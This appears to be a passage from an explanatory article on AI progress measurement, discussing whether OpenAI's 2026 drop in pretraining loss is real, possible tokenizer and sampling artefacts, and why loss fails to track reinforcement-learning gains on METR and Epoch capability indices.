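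This makes the faster fall more surprising. In the usual pattern, every tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed share of the avoidable loss. If the avoidable loss is 0.40 and the share is 10%, three successive increases lower the loss by 0.040, 0.036 and 0.032. Steady growth in computing power should therefore lower the loss more and more slowly.

### How real is the bend in the curve?

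The sevenfold figure is sensitive to small errors because the earlier rate is close to zero. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's estimate as four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

The figures may contain an error because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that they may not correct for this change. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens and a loss of 0.50 per token, or 125 in total. If a new method divides the same passage into 230 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but a loss of about 0.54 per token.

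A change of that size would hide two years of progress at the old rate. Correcting for it over the three years before the bend would raise the earlier rate from 0.022 to about 0.036 and reduce the speed-up from seven times to a little over four. A change in 2024 could have made the earlier line too flat, though it can't have caused a bend in 2026. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

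Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. The sample also contains only code, so it can't show whether models have improved as much at predicting text about history or medicine.

A real bend can also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim to be certain, but considers this the explanation that others must beat. If this is right, the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, is the best guide to the underlying rate. It is roughly twice the earlier slope and a third of the later one.

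*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, offers a partial check by giving Anthropic's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account, since Anthropic hadn't stalled and so had nothing to catch up on. But OpenAI's recovery can't explain any speed-up at Anthropic. The companies also measured loss on different texts, so the sizes of the two speed-ups aren't directly comparable.

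### What loss doesn't tell about tasks

Using loss to track AI progress assumes that better prediction leads to better performance. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, it doesn't capture any improvement from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

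The largest known example is the step from GPT-4o to o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that the two models had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster tracking only loss would have seen almost no change. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. At five index points per doubling of the time horizon, the 22-point gap equals 4.4 doublings. Using the same software for both models on TH1.1, METR measured a similar increase of 4.6 doublings, from a horizon of five minutes for GPT-4o to 119 minutes for o3.

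Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed over a longer period, the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the growth METR measured in the time horizons of OpenAI's models came in those years.

In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's MCI showed a matching break. Three METR researchers, including Kinniment, suggest an explanation in a research note that Techkoll describes. A model's performance depends on how well it predicts each token and how well it uses many tokens in succession, for example to plan, notice a mistake and try again. Both indices allow models to write at length before answering, so improving either ability raises a model's score. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from the second ability until 2025 and more from the first in 2026, the indices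 could have risen smoothly even as the loss began to fall faster.

METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and the researchers present the idea only as a possible explanation. The idea also requires one source of progress to have weakened at about the time the other grew stronger. But researchers can test it. If it is correct, a model with a much lower loss should improve most when it has to answer without writing any intermediate steps. GPT-6 Astra's horizon under that condition was several times longer than GPT-5.5's, as the hypothesis predicts, but the size of the jump is uncertain because so many of the benchmarks in that study were saturated.

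Loss may also become a less useful measure if companies agree to use it as a limit, as Pachocki has proposed. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned this would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. Capability would keep rising through reinforcement learning, whose gains can't be measured by loss, while the measured trend would flatten because of the rule.

Loss also has no fixed relationship to particular tasks. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Even a forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly couldn't tell from it whether a model would finish a three-week software project, so METR would still have to test the model on the project.
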